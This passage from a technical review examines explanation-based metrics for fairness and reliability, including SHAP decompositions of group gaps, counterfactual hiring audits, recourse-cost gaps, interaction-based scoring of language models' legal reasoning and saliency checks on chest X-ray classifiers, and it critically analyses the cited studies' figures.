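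GCIG can also miss a clear case of unequal treatment. One of the five established methods sets a different cut-off for each group, so two people with the same output can receive different decisions purely because of their group. GCIG can't detect this because it explains the output before the cut-off applies. On the bank marketing data, the method with separate cut-offs scored 0.116, better than every network except the one trained on the score.

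The COMPAS figures are also inconsistent. A network without fairness training scored 0.193 in the main comparison but 0.030 in a later experiment that removed parts of the method one at a time. The second figure is lower than the 0.034 that the specially trained network scored in the main comparison. Rescaling may be part of the reason, since the paper's text divides each explanation by its length, while its algorithm divides by the sum of absolute values, which gives smaller numbers. The COMPAS networks also did suspiciously well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.967, whereas Wang and colleagues' network got 68.1% of its predictions right on a dataset of the same 6,172 people. F1 and accuracy are different measures, but a gap this large suggests that one of the inputs revealed the outcome the network was meant to predict.

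Popoola and Sheppard argue that GCIG measures something that outcome statistics miss. Across 140 trained models, its correlation with the equalised odds gap, the sum of the groups' differences in true positive and false positive rates, was only 0.24, so the gap accounted for about 6% of the variation in GCIG. The correlation was 0.38 on the German data and close to zero on Adult. It could be weak because GCIG measures a separate dimension of fairness, or because GCIG mostly reflects how far apart the groups' average features are. Testing GCIG on models with known weights, like Wang and colleagues' logistic regressions, could help distinguish these explanations, but Popoola and Sheppard's experiments don't include any such models.

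## Can explanations show where unequal outcomes come from?

Comparing explanations across groups can reveal unequal reasons behind equal outcomes. Often, though, auditors already know that outcomes are unequal, for example that a bank approves fewer women than men, and want to know what produced the gap. One kind of score derived from explanations divides the gap among the model's input features. Another checks whether protected attributes or their proxies changed a particular person's decision. Recourse scores compare how much the rejected members of each group would have to change to be accepted.

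### Dividing a gap among features

Because SHAP values add up to the model's output minus a shared base value, the gap between two groups' average outputs equals the sum of the gaps in their average SHAP values:

mean f in group 1 − mean f in group 0 = Σⱼ ( mean φⱼ in group 1 − mean φⱼ in group 0 )

Each term on the right is one feature's contribution to the gap. Suppose a lender's score is 0.8 × income + 0.4 × savings, and group 1 is ahead on average by 0.5 units of income and 0.25 units of savings. With interventional SHAP, income contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and savings contribute 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, so income accounts for 80% of the total gap of 0.5.

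*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial for the SHAP software, tests this on 10,000 simulated loan applicants whose true risk of default doesn't depend on their sex. When the simulation subtracts a random amount of up to 30,000 from women's reported incomes, on a scale that runs to about 100,000, the model rates women as riskier, and SHAP attributes the gap between women's and men's ratings to reported income.

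The split can also uncover errors that cancel out. In another run, the training data under-record women's defaults, which makes women look safer, and their job histories, which makes them look riskier. The average scores of men and women show no measurable gap, but the split shows opposite contributions from job history and from a record of purchases from a brand that women buy more often. A woman who has never bought the brand still gets the penalty for job history, without the bonus. Adding sex as an input moves the whole purchase contribution to sex and leaves the job history contribution in place, which separates the error in the default records from the error in the job histories.

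These simulations are an easy test because each of the model's decision trees has only one split. The features therefore can't interact, so there is no joint effect to divide among them.

A feature's share of a gap does not show whether using the feature is unjust. The SHAP tutorial points out that the split would look the same if women's incomes were really lower and not just under-reported. Under-reporting calls for better income data, which would make the model more accurate and its outcomes more equal. If the difference is real, the question is whether a lender may use income when it predicts repayment and one group has less of it. In the 80% example, a regulator could reasonably object to the 20% from savings and accept the 80% from income.

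The share may also be a poor guide to closing the gap. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) notes that dividing a disparity among features ignores causal relationships between them. If each extra unit of income leads people to save another half unit, the income difference of 0.5 causes the whole savings difference of 0.25. Equalising incomes would then eventually close the entire gap, although the split attributes only 80% of it to income.

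### From scores to decisions

The additive split is exact for scores but not for yes-or-no decisions, because a cut-off makes the effect of one feature depend on the others. If income adds 0.4 to an applicant's score, savings add 0.2 and the cut-off is 0.5, the applicant needs both to be approved.

The same thing happens to whole groups. Suppose the lender's scores follow a bell curve in each of two groups, with averages of 0 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the lender approves anyone who scores above 2. It approves 2.3% of the first group and 6.7% of the second, a gap of 4.4 percentage points. Equalising incomes first would remove 73% of this gap. Equalising savings first would remove 14%, and equalising incomes afterwards would remove the other 86%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 would widen the approval gap to 19.7 points, although the average scores would still differ by 0.5.

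Equal averages don't guarantee equal decisions either. In Mougan and colleagues' example with the squared feature, every average contribution to the gap is zero, yet a cut-off can accept members of only one group. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) concludes that this kind of split is neither sufficient nor necessary to prove demographic parity.

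*Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) applies Shapley's rule to the demographic parity gap. The method divides each person's predicted probability by their group's share of the population and reverses the sign for one group. The average over everyone is then the difference between the groups' average probabilities, which Shapley's rule splits among the features. That difference matches the expected gap in decisions only if the model decides at random according to its probabilities, approving someone with a probability of 0.6 in 60% of cases, whereas lenders normally use a cut-off.

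A gap in actual decisions can be divided among features by recomputing it with different subsets of them, but the result depends heavily on the rule for dividing it. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) trained a model on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. They compared the true positive rates of men and women, meaning the share of high earners of each sex that the model correctly identified. They divided each rate by the 50% that a coin toss would achieve, and on this scale men were ahead by 0.482, or about 24 percentage points in the original rates. They split the gap by Shapley's rule and by several alternatives, including the equal surplus rule, which gives each feature the gap it produces alone and divides the remainder equally.

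| Feature | Shapley's rule | Equal surplus rule |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.430 | 0.817 |
| Weekly hours | 0.281 | 0.218 |
| Years of education | 0.067 | −0.152 |
| Marital status | −0.296 | −0.402 |

Both columns add up to the same gap, apart from rounding. Age accounts for 89% of it under Shapley's rule and about 170% under the equal surplus rule, where larger negative contributions from other features offset it. Sampling error doesn't explain the disagreement, since the 95% confidence interval for age under Shapley's rule is 0.366 to 0.493. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues use a majority vote among five rules to decide whether each feature makes a significant contribution. All five agree that age and weekly hours widen the gap, so the direction of these contributions is fairly secure, but the vote doesn't measure their size. When the researchers adjusted the model's predictions to equalise error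 rates, the gap fell to 0.047 and no feature's contribution remained significant, which is a useful check that the method doesn't find significant contributions in every case.

A feature's contribution to each group's outcomes matters, as well as the difference between those contributions. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues imagine a model in which income raises acceptance rates for both sexes, but more for men. Reducing the role of income would narrow the gap by lowering both rates. Marital status could contribute just as much to the gap by raising men's rate and lowering women's. Reducing its role would then lower men's rate and raise women's.

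### Fixing one feature for everyone

Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, look for the source of a gap by changing the model's inputs, using a four-step method called the fairness partial dependence plot.

1. Set one feature to the same value for every applicant and leave the others alone.
2. Run the existing model on the altered applicants, without retraining it.
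3. Test whether the decisions still differ significantly between the groups.
4. Repeat for the feature's other values, and plot the test statistic against the value.

A feature counts as a candidate variable if any value brings the p-value above 0.05. The test can check for equal approval rates, equal error rates or another definition of outcome fairness.

The method was applied to 1,000 German loans, 310 of them to women. One decision tree failed the test for equal approval rates with a p-value of 0.0216, although gender was not an input. Six of its 14 features were candidate variables, including the length of the loan, credit history and whether the applicant had a telephone. Recording everyone as having no telephone raised the p-value to 0.5195. The AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random good borrower above a random bad one, fell only slightly, from 0.8393 to 0.8325.

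The telephone variable was only weakly associated with gender and with default, so an auditor searching for proxies by correlation would probably have missed it. Hurlin and colleagues explain that several features can jointly stand in for gender, and holding one of them constant breaks the combination. Retraining the tree without a candidate variable was less effective. The tree still failed when they removed credit history, loan purpose or savings, because a retrained model can pick up the same information from related features. Removing the applicant's bank account status cut the AUC to 0.6727.

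The German results come from the same loans that trained the model, but the method also worked on separate test data from a set of 25,983 credit card clients in Taiwan. A model for the Taiwan clients failed with a p-value of 0.0218. Assigning every client the same previous payment fixed this and lowered the AUC only from 0.7701 to 0.7674.

The plot is better at finding a workable repair than at explaining a gap. A candidate variable is any feature that can change the test's result, and the same tree had six, so it makes little sense to call any of them the cause. As with GPF_FAE, passing the test doesn't prove equal treatment. Trying many values of many features also makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. Some passes are trivial, as when one value of account status led the tree to class all 1,000 applicants as good borrowers. Hurlin and colleagues counted this as fair because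 the decisions no longer depended on gender.

### Neutralising proxies in a single case

A statistic about groups can't tell a rejected candidate whether their own decision was affected. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes an audit that examines each decision with two queries to the hiring system. The first query obtains the candidate's score, s(x). For the second, the auditor sets the protected attributes and any listed proxies to the values of an advantaged group, leaves the qualifications alone, and obtains a new score, s(x′). The shift is

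Δ = s(x) − s(x′)

and a negative shift means that the protected attributes lowered the score. The audit flags the decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the pass mark. A flagged candidate is "harmed" if they failed but would have passed with the altered values. The auditor needs no access to the inside of the system and no model of cause and effect.

Barach could not test commercial hiring software, so he trained a logistic regression on the Adult census data and treated a predicted income above $50,000 as selection for a job. The protected attributes were sex, race and being over 40, and the qualifications were education, weekly hours and type of employer. Among 14,653 test cases, women's selection rate was 7.8% of men's. US guidelines treat anything below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. The audit flagged 8.0% of the decisions, and 0.9% involved harmed candidates. One of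 these candidates scored 28.1 and failed, but would have scored 66.3 with altered values.

The other 7.1% must be people who passed but would have failed with the advantaged group's values. This is odd because those values should raise scores. It probably happens because of how the audit handles age. The audit treats people under 40 as the advantaged group because US law protects older workers, but older workers tend to earn more in census data, so the model can favor the group that the law protects.

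The audit's proposed correction, which replaces every flagged decision with the result of the second query, raised women's selection rate from 7.8% to 44.9% of men's. The published figures imply that women's rate rose from about 1.4% to 3.6% while men's fell from about 18% to 8%, so rejecting more men raised the ratio about as much as selecting more women did. Barach recommends sending flagged cases to a human reviewer instead of correcting them automatically.

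Barach reports that the size of the shift identifies flagged decisions with an AUC of 0.963. Because the same two queries define which decisions count as flagged, this shows only that large shifts tend to cross the pass mark, not that the audit finds independently confirmed discrimination. It is more informative to compare this result with the share of a candidate's total attribution that comes from protected features, which had an AUC of 0.265, worse than guessing. Protected features may make up a large share of the explanation for a candidate who is far below the pass mark and would fail anyway, while a small contribution can decide a borderline case. Attribution shares are therefore a poor way to find the individuals whose decisions would have been different.

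The audit can't detect proxies that nobody has listed. If the lender penalises a postcode by 0.4, the shift for someone who lives there is −0.4 when the auditor lists postcode as a proxy, but zero otherwise. Barach's results on the COMPAS reoffending data, with race as the only listed attribute, show how much the audit can miss. The rate of favourable predictions was 27.2 percentage points lower for African-American defendants than for white ones, but their average shift was only −1.2 points, and the audit flagged 2.7% of decisions. Correcting these decisions raised the ratio between the groups' rates from 0.645 to just 0.703.

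The rest of the gap came through features that Barach had classed as legitimate, such as age and previous offences. He calls this "proxy leakage", but the figures would be the same if previous offences were a proper basis for the prediction. Someone has to decide before the audit which features are qualifications and which are proxies. A longer list of proxies catches more indirect discrimination, but if it includes every feature that differs between groups, the second query will also erase real qualifications.

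### Comparing the cost of recourse

Recourse scores ask what rejected people could do next. An attribution doesn't generally show how far a feature would have to move to change the decision, so these scores use counterfactual explanations. For a linear model that approves anyone with w·x + b above zero, the recourse cost is the straight-line distance to the approval boundary:

r(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

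The numerator is the applicant's shortfall in score. The denominator is the length of the weight vector, which is how much the score rises per unit of distance in the direction that raises it fastest. With weights of 0.8 on income and 0.4 on savings, the length is √(0.64 + 0.16), or about 0.89. For someone who is 0.2 short, the smallest sufficient change is to raise income by 0.2 and savings by 0.1, a distance of about 0.22. If rejected members of one group fall short by 0.2 on average and those of another by 0.6, their average distances are about 0.22 and 0.67. Some researchers call this average a group's burden. The fairness score is the gap between the two averages, about 0.45.

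Recourse can be unequal even when outcomes are equal. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) describes a lender who approves everyone with above-average income. Two groups have the same average income, but incomes in one are twice as spread out. The lender approves half of each group, and in the example these are exactly the people who deserve approval, so demographic parity and equal error rates both hold. If the standard deviations are 1 and 2, rejected applicants need an average of 0.8 more units of income for approval in the first group and 1.6 in the second.

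A group's burden is an average over only its rejected members, so two groups can have equal burdens and unequal outcomes. A lender could reject 10% of one group and 60% of another, with the same average shortfall in both. The burden can also rise when a group's treatment improves. Suppose three rejected applicants have shortfalls of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, which average 0.4. If the lender then approves the first, the group's burden rises to 0.55, although nobody is worse off.

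Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, tested whether training could reduce the gap in burden. They used three lending datasets and the COMPAS data published by the news organisation ProPublica. They compared men and women in the German and COMPAS data, married and other clients in the credit card data, and people above and below 35 in the Give Me Some Credit data. They trained support vector machines, classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes, with an added penalty for unequal burdens. The table gives the average reduction in the gap compared with ordinary training.

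| Data | Linear model, training data | Linear model, test data | Curved boundary, training data | Curved boundary, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 80% | 0% | 91% | 23% |
| Credit card default | 52% | 29% | 51% | 50% |
| ProPublica | 84% | 16% | 99% | 23% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 90% | 9% | 100% | 55% |

Accuracy fell by no more than 1%, but most of the improvement disappeared on new people. Small samples are a plausible reason. The ProPublica experiment used 1,000 people and 402 features, so the model could equalise burdens among the 800 people it trained on in many ways that didn't apply to the other 200. The credit card experiment had 5,000 people and only 13 features, and its curved-boundary model kept nearly all the improvement.

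For other types of model, Gupta and colleagues estimated the distance to the boundary with LIME and retrained with less weight on rejected people who were far from it. The gap on test data fell by 14% to 100%. Some reductions were much larger on test data than on training data, which also suggests that the measurements were noisy. For example, the gap for a logistic regression on Give Me Some Credit fell by 100% on test data and 20% on training data.

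A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that recourse is easier for anyone. *FaiR-N* (2020) presents a method that trains neural networks to equalise the burden between groups while also moving the decision boundary further from the training examples on average. The extra distance makes decisions more robust, because a small error in someone's data is less likely to change the result, but it also means that a rejected person has to change more to be accepted. Anyone using a recourse gap as a fairness score should therefore also report the average change needed in each group.

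### Who sets the cost of a change?

The distance formula needs a common unit for changes in different features. Gupta and colleagues allow each feature to have its own weight, but set all the weights to 1 in their experiments. They also don't restrict the changes to ones that a person could make. If a model uses age or sex, the smallest change that leads to approval may include becoming younger or changing sex, and the formula will count this as a partial solution.

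Better estimates of the effort needed to change each feature would not be enough if the same estimates applied to everyone. In a linear model, the easiest route for someone with three times the shortfall is the same set of changes, three times as large. If everyone can change the same features without limit, the groups with shortfalls of 0.2 and 0.6 will therefore have burdens in a ratio of one to three, whatever the estimates are. The recourse score then adds little to a comparison of the scores themselves. It adds information about effort only if the estimates or the possible changes differ between people. For example, if members of one group need twice as many job applications to get the same pay rise, the same distance is twice the burden for them.

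A loan file doesn't show how hard it would be for an applicant to make each change, and the people who could supply this information have different interests. A lender may underestimate how hard it is to raise an income. Applicants know their own circumstances but have a reason to exaggerate the difficulty. An outside auditor could estimate difficulty from how often people in each group make a given change, though a change may be rare because it is hard or because few people want it. Since the choice of difficulty estimates can create or remove a gap between groups, anyone who publishes a recourse score should also publish the estimates and explain who chose them.

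Changes to one feature also affect others. In an example from von Kügelgen and colleagues, a higher income will probably increase a person's savings too. Suppose again that each extra unit of income adds half a unit of savings. A unit of income then adds 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0 to the lender's score, while the formula without causal effects counts only 0.8. Someone who is 0.4 short needs 0.4 more units of income, not 0.5. But if people in another group have to support relatives and can't save any of the extra income, an applicant from that group who is equally far from the boundary still needs 0.5, which is a 25% larger pay rise.

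Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore replace distance with the effort required by the easiest action that would succeed once its effects on other features are included. This requires a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others and on unobserved circumstances. They first infer the circumstances that fit the applicant's record, then apply the action and calculate the resulting features and the new decision. The score is the difference between the groups' average effort. On the Adult data, they found unequal recourse both between groups and for individuals.

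This is a better measure of effort if the causal model is right, but nobody knows the true equations for income, savings and employment. Researchers have to estimate them from data, which requires further assumptions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that no unobserved factor influences several features at once. Family wealth could easily violate this assumption, because it can affect education, income and savings all at once.

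A causal model can also show that a higher cost comes from people's circumstances rather than the classifier. In the savings example, the lender applies the same formula to everyone, and the extra cost comes from one group's obligations to relatives. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that interventions such as subsidies or tax breaks for a disadvantaged group may sometimes be a better remedy than changing the classifier.

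## How much of a model's reasoning would an expert accept?

A model can treat every group alike and still reach its answers for reasons that no expert would accept. Some researchers therefore measure reliability as the share of a model's reasons that an expert would endorse. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, does this for language models that read a short description of a legal case and name the crime. A simpler version in medical imaging checks whether a classifier's evidence lies where radiologists marked the disease.

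### Splitting an answer into interactions

In the legal study, two senior legal experts choose ten informative phrases from a case. The researchers hide these phrases in every possible combination, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the text, and leave the rest of the text visible. To hide a phrase, they replace the numbers that represent it inside the model with a neutral baseline. For each version, they record the model's score for the same answer. The score is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the answer. If the answer has several tokens, they add up the tokens' scores.

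They then describe the scores as a sum of interactions. An AND interaction adds its effect to the score only when all its phrases are visible. Game theorists call this effect the Harsanyi dividend:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

Here S is a set of phrases, the sum runs over every subset T of S (including the empty set and S itself), and v(T) is the score when only the phrases in T are visible. Suppose the score for "assault" is 0 with "bit" and "slightly injured" both hidden, 0.3 with only "bit" visible, 0.2 with only "slightly injured" visible, and 0.9 with both visible. The single phrases have effects of 0.3 and 0.2. The pair has an effect of 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.4. The three effects add up to the full score of 0.9.

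An OR interaction adds its effect when at least one of its phrases is visible, which suits phrases that can stand in for each other. Suppose the score is 1 if either of two phrases is visible and 0 otherwise. Describing this with AND interactions takes three effects: 1 for each phrase, and −1 for the pair to remove the double counting. A single OR interaction with an effect of 1 gives the same scores. Many mixtures of AND and OR interactions fit the same scores, so the researchers choose the one whose absolute effects have the smallest sum. They then discard effects below a small threshold.

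### The experts' verdict

Sixteen legal experts and volunteers sort the phrases by majority vote. Relevant phrases are direct reasons for the charge. Irrelevant phrases describe the circumstances, such as the time of day. Forbidden phrases are misleading and should not count, such as a description of what somebody else did.

An AND effect is reliable if its interaction contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. The researchers divide each OR effect equally among its phrases and accept the portion that goes to relevant phrases. The final score is the ratio of reliable effects:

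ratio = Σ |reliable effects| / Σ |all effects|

In one case, Andy and Bob have an argument with Charlie. Andy chases Charlie with an axe, bites him and injures him slightly. Bob hits Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie dies. SaulLM-7B, a model trained on English legal texts, correctly answers that Andy's crime is assault. These are six of the effects on its score for that answer:

| Interaction | Effect | Experts' verdict |
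|---|---|---|
| "slightly injured" | +0.47 | Accepted |
| "bit" | +0.33 | Accepted |
| "bit" OR "slightly injured" | +0.10 | Accepted |
| "death" | −1.04 | Rejected |
| "with a shovel" | +0.93 | Rejected |
| "injuring" | +0.19 | Rejected |

The rejected phrases describe what Bob did. In absolute value, the accepted effects total 0.90 and the rejected ones 2.16, so the ratio for these six is 0.90 / 3.06, or about 29%. With the full set of effects, the ratio is 41.5% for SaulLM-7B and, on the same case, 44.5% for BAI-Law-13B, a model trained on Chinese legal texts.

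Ignoring the signs makes a large difference. With signs, the three rejected effects add up to only +0.08, because "death" almost cancels the other two, so the accepted effects provide 0.90 of the net 0.98, or 92%. The net figure describes this particular answer fairly but hides how the score for Andy's assault depends on what Bob did. If Bob had used his fists, that score would lose the 0.93 for "with a shovel" and keep the −1.04 for "death", even though Andy did nothing different. The ratio of absolute effects is more useful for finding this kind of dependence.

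### What the legal study found

The study covered five datasets, two in English and three in Chinese, with 100 randomly chosen cases from each. The researchers tested two legal models, SaulLM-7B on the English cases and BAI-Law-13B on the Chinese ones. They also tested two general-purpose models with 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, on cases in both languages. They report that over half of the effects were unacceptable for both the legal and the general-purpose models.

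"Over half" is hard to interpret without knowing what a model would score if it gave everything equal weight. In the assault case, the experts marked four phrases as relevant, two as irrelevant and four as forbidden, so a model that gave each phrase the same effect would score 40%. If it spread its effects evenly over pairs of phrases, it would score 31%, because only 14 of the 45 possible pairs contain a relevant phrase and no forbidden one. By this standard, ratios of 41.5% and 44.5% are poor, little better than the models would have scored if they did not distinguish Andy's actions from Bob's.

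The same models scored about 77% on a simpler case, in which Andy punches Bob into a coma. Four of the ten phrases were again relevant, but none was forbidden, so interactions spread evenly over all pairs of phrases would score 67%. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the scoring rule, which accepts an interaction that combines a relevant phrase with an irrelevant one but rejects any that contains a forbidden phrase. The researchers also added emotional words and occupations to some cases to see whether the models would use them, so they partly chose how many unacceptable phrases there were. The ratio ranged from about 30% to 87% across the individual cases they describe, so an average depends heavily on which cases are included.

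A robbery case shows a more serious problem with the ratio. Two men with a knife rob Andy, a judge, on his way home from work. SaulLM-7B answered "Robbery". When the researchers changed Andy's occupation to "a volunteer" or "a programmer", the answer became "Not mentioned". With "a lawyer" or "a policeman", it stayed "Robbery". The victim's occupation has no bearing on whether this was a robbery, so the changed answers are clear evidence of a fault.

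The ratio barely changed with the occupation, staying between about 81% and 84% for all five. The interaction between the occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" had one of the effects that changed most, falling from 0.22 to 0.06 when the judge became a volunteer. The scoring rule counts this effect as reliable because "belongings" is a relevant phrase. The interactions helped the researchers see where the occupation entered the model's reasoning, but the swap revealed the bias, and anyone can make such a swap without computing interactions.

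The study also measures how far positive and negative effects offset each other:

cancellation = 1 − ( |sum of AND effects| + |sum of OR effects| ) / Σ |all effects|

For the six effects in the assault case, this is 1 − (0.88 + 0.10) / 3.06, or 68%. Fourteen of the fifteen averages for a model on a dataset were above 60%, and the highest was 98%. The exception was SaulLM-7B on European human rights cases, at 30%. The researchers regard cancelling effects as a sign of noise. Some may be, but a legal case usually contains facts for and against a charge, and a model that weighed them properly would also have effects of both signs.

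### Does the model reason by these interactions?

The researchers argue that interactions are faithful because they reproduce the model's score on every masked version of the text. But the arithmetic guarantees this exact fit, so it gives no reason to think that the model works by ANDs and ORs. If each set of phrases, starting with the smallest, is assigned whatever part of the score its subsets leave unexplained, the effects will always add up to the right score, whatever the model is. The same procedure would fit 1,024 random numbers perfectly.

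Sparsity, meaning that a few interactions account for nearly all of a model's output, is an empirical finding, since reproducing a table of random numbers would take most of its interactions. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, kept only the 100 strongest interactions, out of about 2,000 possible for most of their models. These accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the outputs on masked inputs, for image classifiers as well as language models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) likewise reports very small errors with the top 3% to 5% of interactions.

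Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this. If the model's average score rises steadily, without abrupt changes, as more parts of the input become visible, the number of strong interactions usually has a low upper limit. No search could compress arbitrary numbers this far, so the result is evidence about the models, even though the extraction method searches for sparse answers and the legal study trained the neutral baseline to make them sparser.

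The network doesn't necessarily compute these interactions on its way to an answer. Zhang and colleagues accept that interactions are only one possible representation and are not fully equivalent to the function the network has learned. This matters more for the ratio than for the fit, because two descriptions that fit equally well can give different ratios. For example, suppose the score is 1 if either of two phrases is visible, and one phrase is relevant and the other irrelevant. A description with AND interactions has effects of 1, 1 and −1, which give a ratio of 67%, while a description with one OR interaction gives 50%. If the second phrase is forbidden, the AND description gives 33% and the OR description still gives 50%, although the model's behaviour is the same in all four cases.

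Another difficulty is that a ratio based on the strong effects leaves out the weak ones, which can add up to more. In the punching case, the 50 strongest interactions in SaulLM-7B had an average strength of 0.078 and the other 1,998 had an average of 0.005, so the strong ones total 3.9 and the weak ones about 10. The weak effects may mostly cancel, which would explain why the fit holds without them. Including them in the ratio wouldn't necessarily help, since *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) notes that small noise in the output can change the extracted effects considerably. Interactions among many phrases are affected most, because an effect for six phrases adds and subtracts 64 separate scores, each with its own error.

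Masking raises doubts about individual effects as well. The AND effect for "death" comes from a text that shows this phrase and hides the other nine, including everything Andy did. The text still names Andy and Bob as defendants in the same case. A careful reader who saw only this fragment might also expect a more serious charge than assault. The effect of −1.04 could mean that the model confuses Bob's actions with Andy's, or it could be a sensible response to an incomplete text.

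The experts' standard is also open to dispute. Three of the sixteen annotators thought "had an argument" was relevant to Andy's charge, and three thought the same of "hit", which describes Bob. Both views are reasonable, because an argument can bear on intent or provocation, and many legal systems hold a defendant responsible for what an accomplice does. The researchers chose simple cases to avoid such disagreements, but real courts mostly need help with harder ones.

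The researchers found that most of the effects involved only a few phrases, and they take this as evidence against long chains of reasoning in language models. But when they compared the two legal models, they asked for the charge in one word, so neither model could reason in writing before it answered. All four models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. The result is therefore weak evidence about large models that work through a case at length.

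### Does a low ratio predict mistakes?

The comparison of the two legal models can't show whether a low ratio is associated with mistakes, because it included only cases that the models judged correctly. A proper test would compute the ratio for new cases, including some the model gets wrong, and check whether a low ratio predicts errors. It should also check whether using the ratio along with the model's confidence predicts errors better than confidence alone, which is much easier to obtain.

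*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from the same group, examines whether different models use the same interactions. It compares pairs of openly available language models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, when both predicted the same next token from the same text. An interaction counted as shared if it was strong in both models and had the same sign. Shared interactions involved fewer phrases and cancelled each other out less than the others did, and more advanced models shared more interactions.

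In a related test on image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues trained two identical networks on separate halves of a dataset and checked which of the first network's interactions also appeared in the second. More than 70% of the total strength of single-part interactions carried over, but only about 33% of the strength of six-part interactions did. Positive effects carried over more often than negative ones (42.7% against 31.6%).

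These results make it plausible that simple interactions are less likely to be accidents of the training data. But they measure agreement between models, and two models can share a mistake. In the assault case, the single phrase "death" had a negative effect in both SaulLM-7B (−1.04) and BAI-Law-13B (−0.43). The experts rejected this interaction, although it is simple and appears in two separately trained models.

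### Attributions and radiologists' regions

Radiologists can judge a model's evidence by outlining the disease on an X-ray. The score is the share of the attribution that falls inside the outline, which has to be compared with the size of the outlined region. If a region covers 4% of the image and receives 20% of the attribution, the attribution is five times as concentrated there as it would be if spread evenly. A region that covers half the image and receives 60% has a much higher share, but its attribution is only 1.2 times as concentrated as an even spread.

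Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested this kind of agreement on X-rays with boxes drawn around signs of pneumonia. They selected as many of the highest-attribution pixels as there were pixels in the boxes, then divided the area where the two overlapped by the total area covered by either. Because the two areas are the same size, a score of u means that 2u / (1 + u) of the selected pixels lay inside the boxes. An ordinary network scored 0.10 with integrated gradients, so about 18% of the selected pixels lay inside the boxes. Its AUC was 0.76, so it could detect pneumonia reasonably well even though most of its strongest attributions lay outside the boxes.

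The researchers then made the training data misleading. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one X-ray view (front to back or back to front), and in testing most came from the opposite view. They compared ordinary training with methods that use the boxes to discourage the network from relying on the rest of the image. GradMask penalises gradients outside the boxes. ActDiff scrambles the pixels outside the boxes and penalises any change in the network's activations. Adversarial training makes the activations for the scrambled and original images hard to tell apart.

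| Training method | AUC on the test data | Approximate share inside the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 10% |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 10% |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 4% |

The ordinary network's AUC of 0.20 is far worse than guessing because the network had learned to recognise the X-ray view. ActDiff helped most but had the lowest share inside the boxes of the four, while GradMask had the highest share and did no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues found no reliable link between agreement with the marked regions and performance on the shifted data in their real X-ray experiments, although they did find one in artificial images with a planted cue. They used small samples and extreme shifts, so the link may be stronger elsewhere. One likely reason they found no reliable link in the real X-rays is that a misleading cue, such as the view, can also affect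 the pixels inside a box.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran a larger study, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They explained the predictions with Grad-CAM, an attribution method that produces a coarse heatmap from a network's late layers. For 520 findings that radiologists had outlined at Stanford, the hottest point of the map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the vision transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, chose one inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

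To look for errors, Chapagai and colleagues needed a region that a computer could find on every X-ray, so they used the whole chest. They divided the chest's share of the attribution by its share of the image. For the convolutional network, typical values were around 1.6 for both correct findings and false alarms. The table compares how well this concentration score and the network's own confidence separated the two, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

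| Hospital | Concentration in the chest | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The concentration score appeared to work in Hanoi, but it did worse than confidence, and much of its success came from differences in which diseases the network had flagged. Adding it to a confidence-based error detector tuned at the NIH lowered the detector's AUC in Hanoi by 0.023. At the NIH, findings with more concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often at the same level of confidence, so the detector treated concentration as a sign of error, but in Hanoi it was a sign that the finding was correct. Chapagai and colleagues attribute the overall failure to the fact that a confident false alarm comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so its heatmap looks as sensible as that of a correct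 finding.

Using the whole chest as the standard is lenient, and a score based on outlined disease might better separate a classifier's errors from its correct answers. But a new patient's X-ray has no outline until a radiologist has read it, and by then the radiologist's diagnosis is available too. Such a score is therefore better suited to auditing a classifier on old cases than to checking it on new ones.

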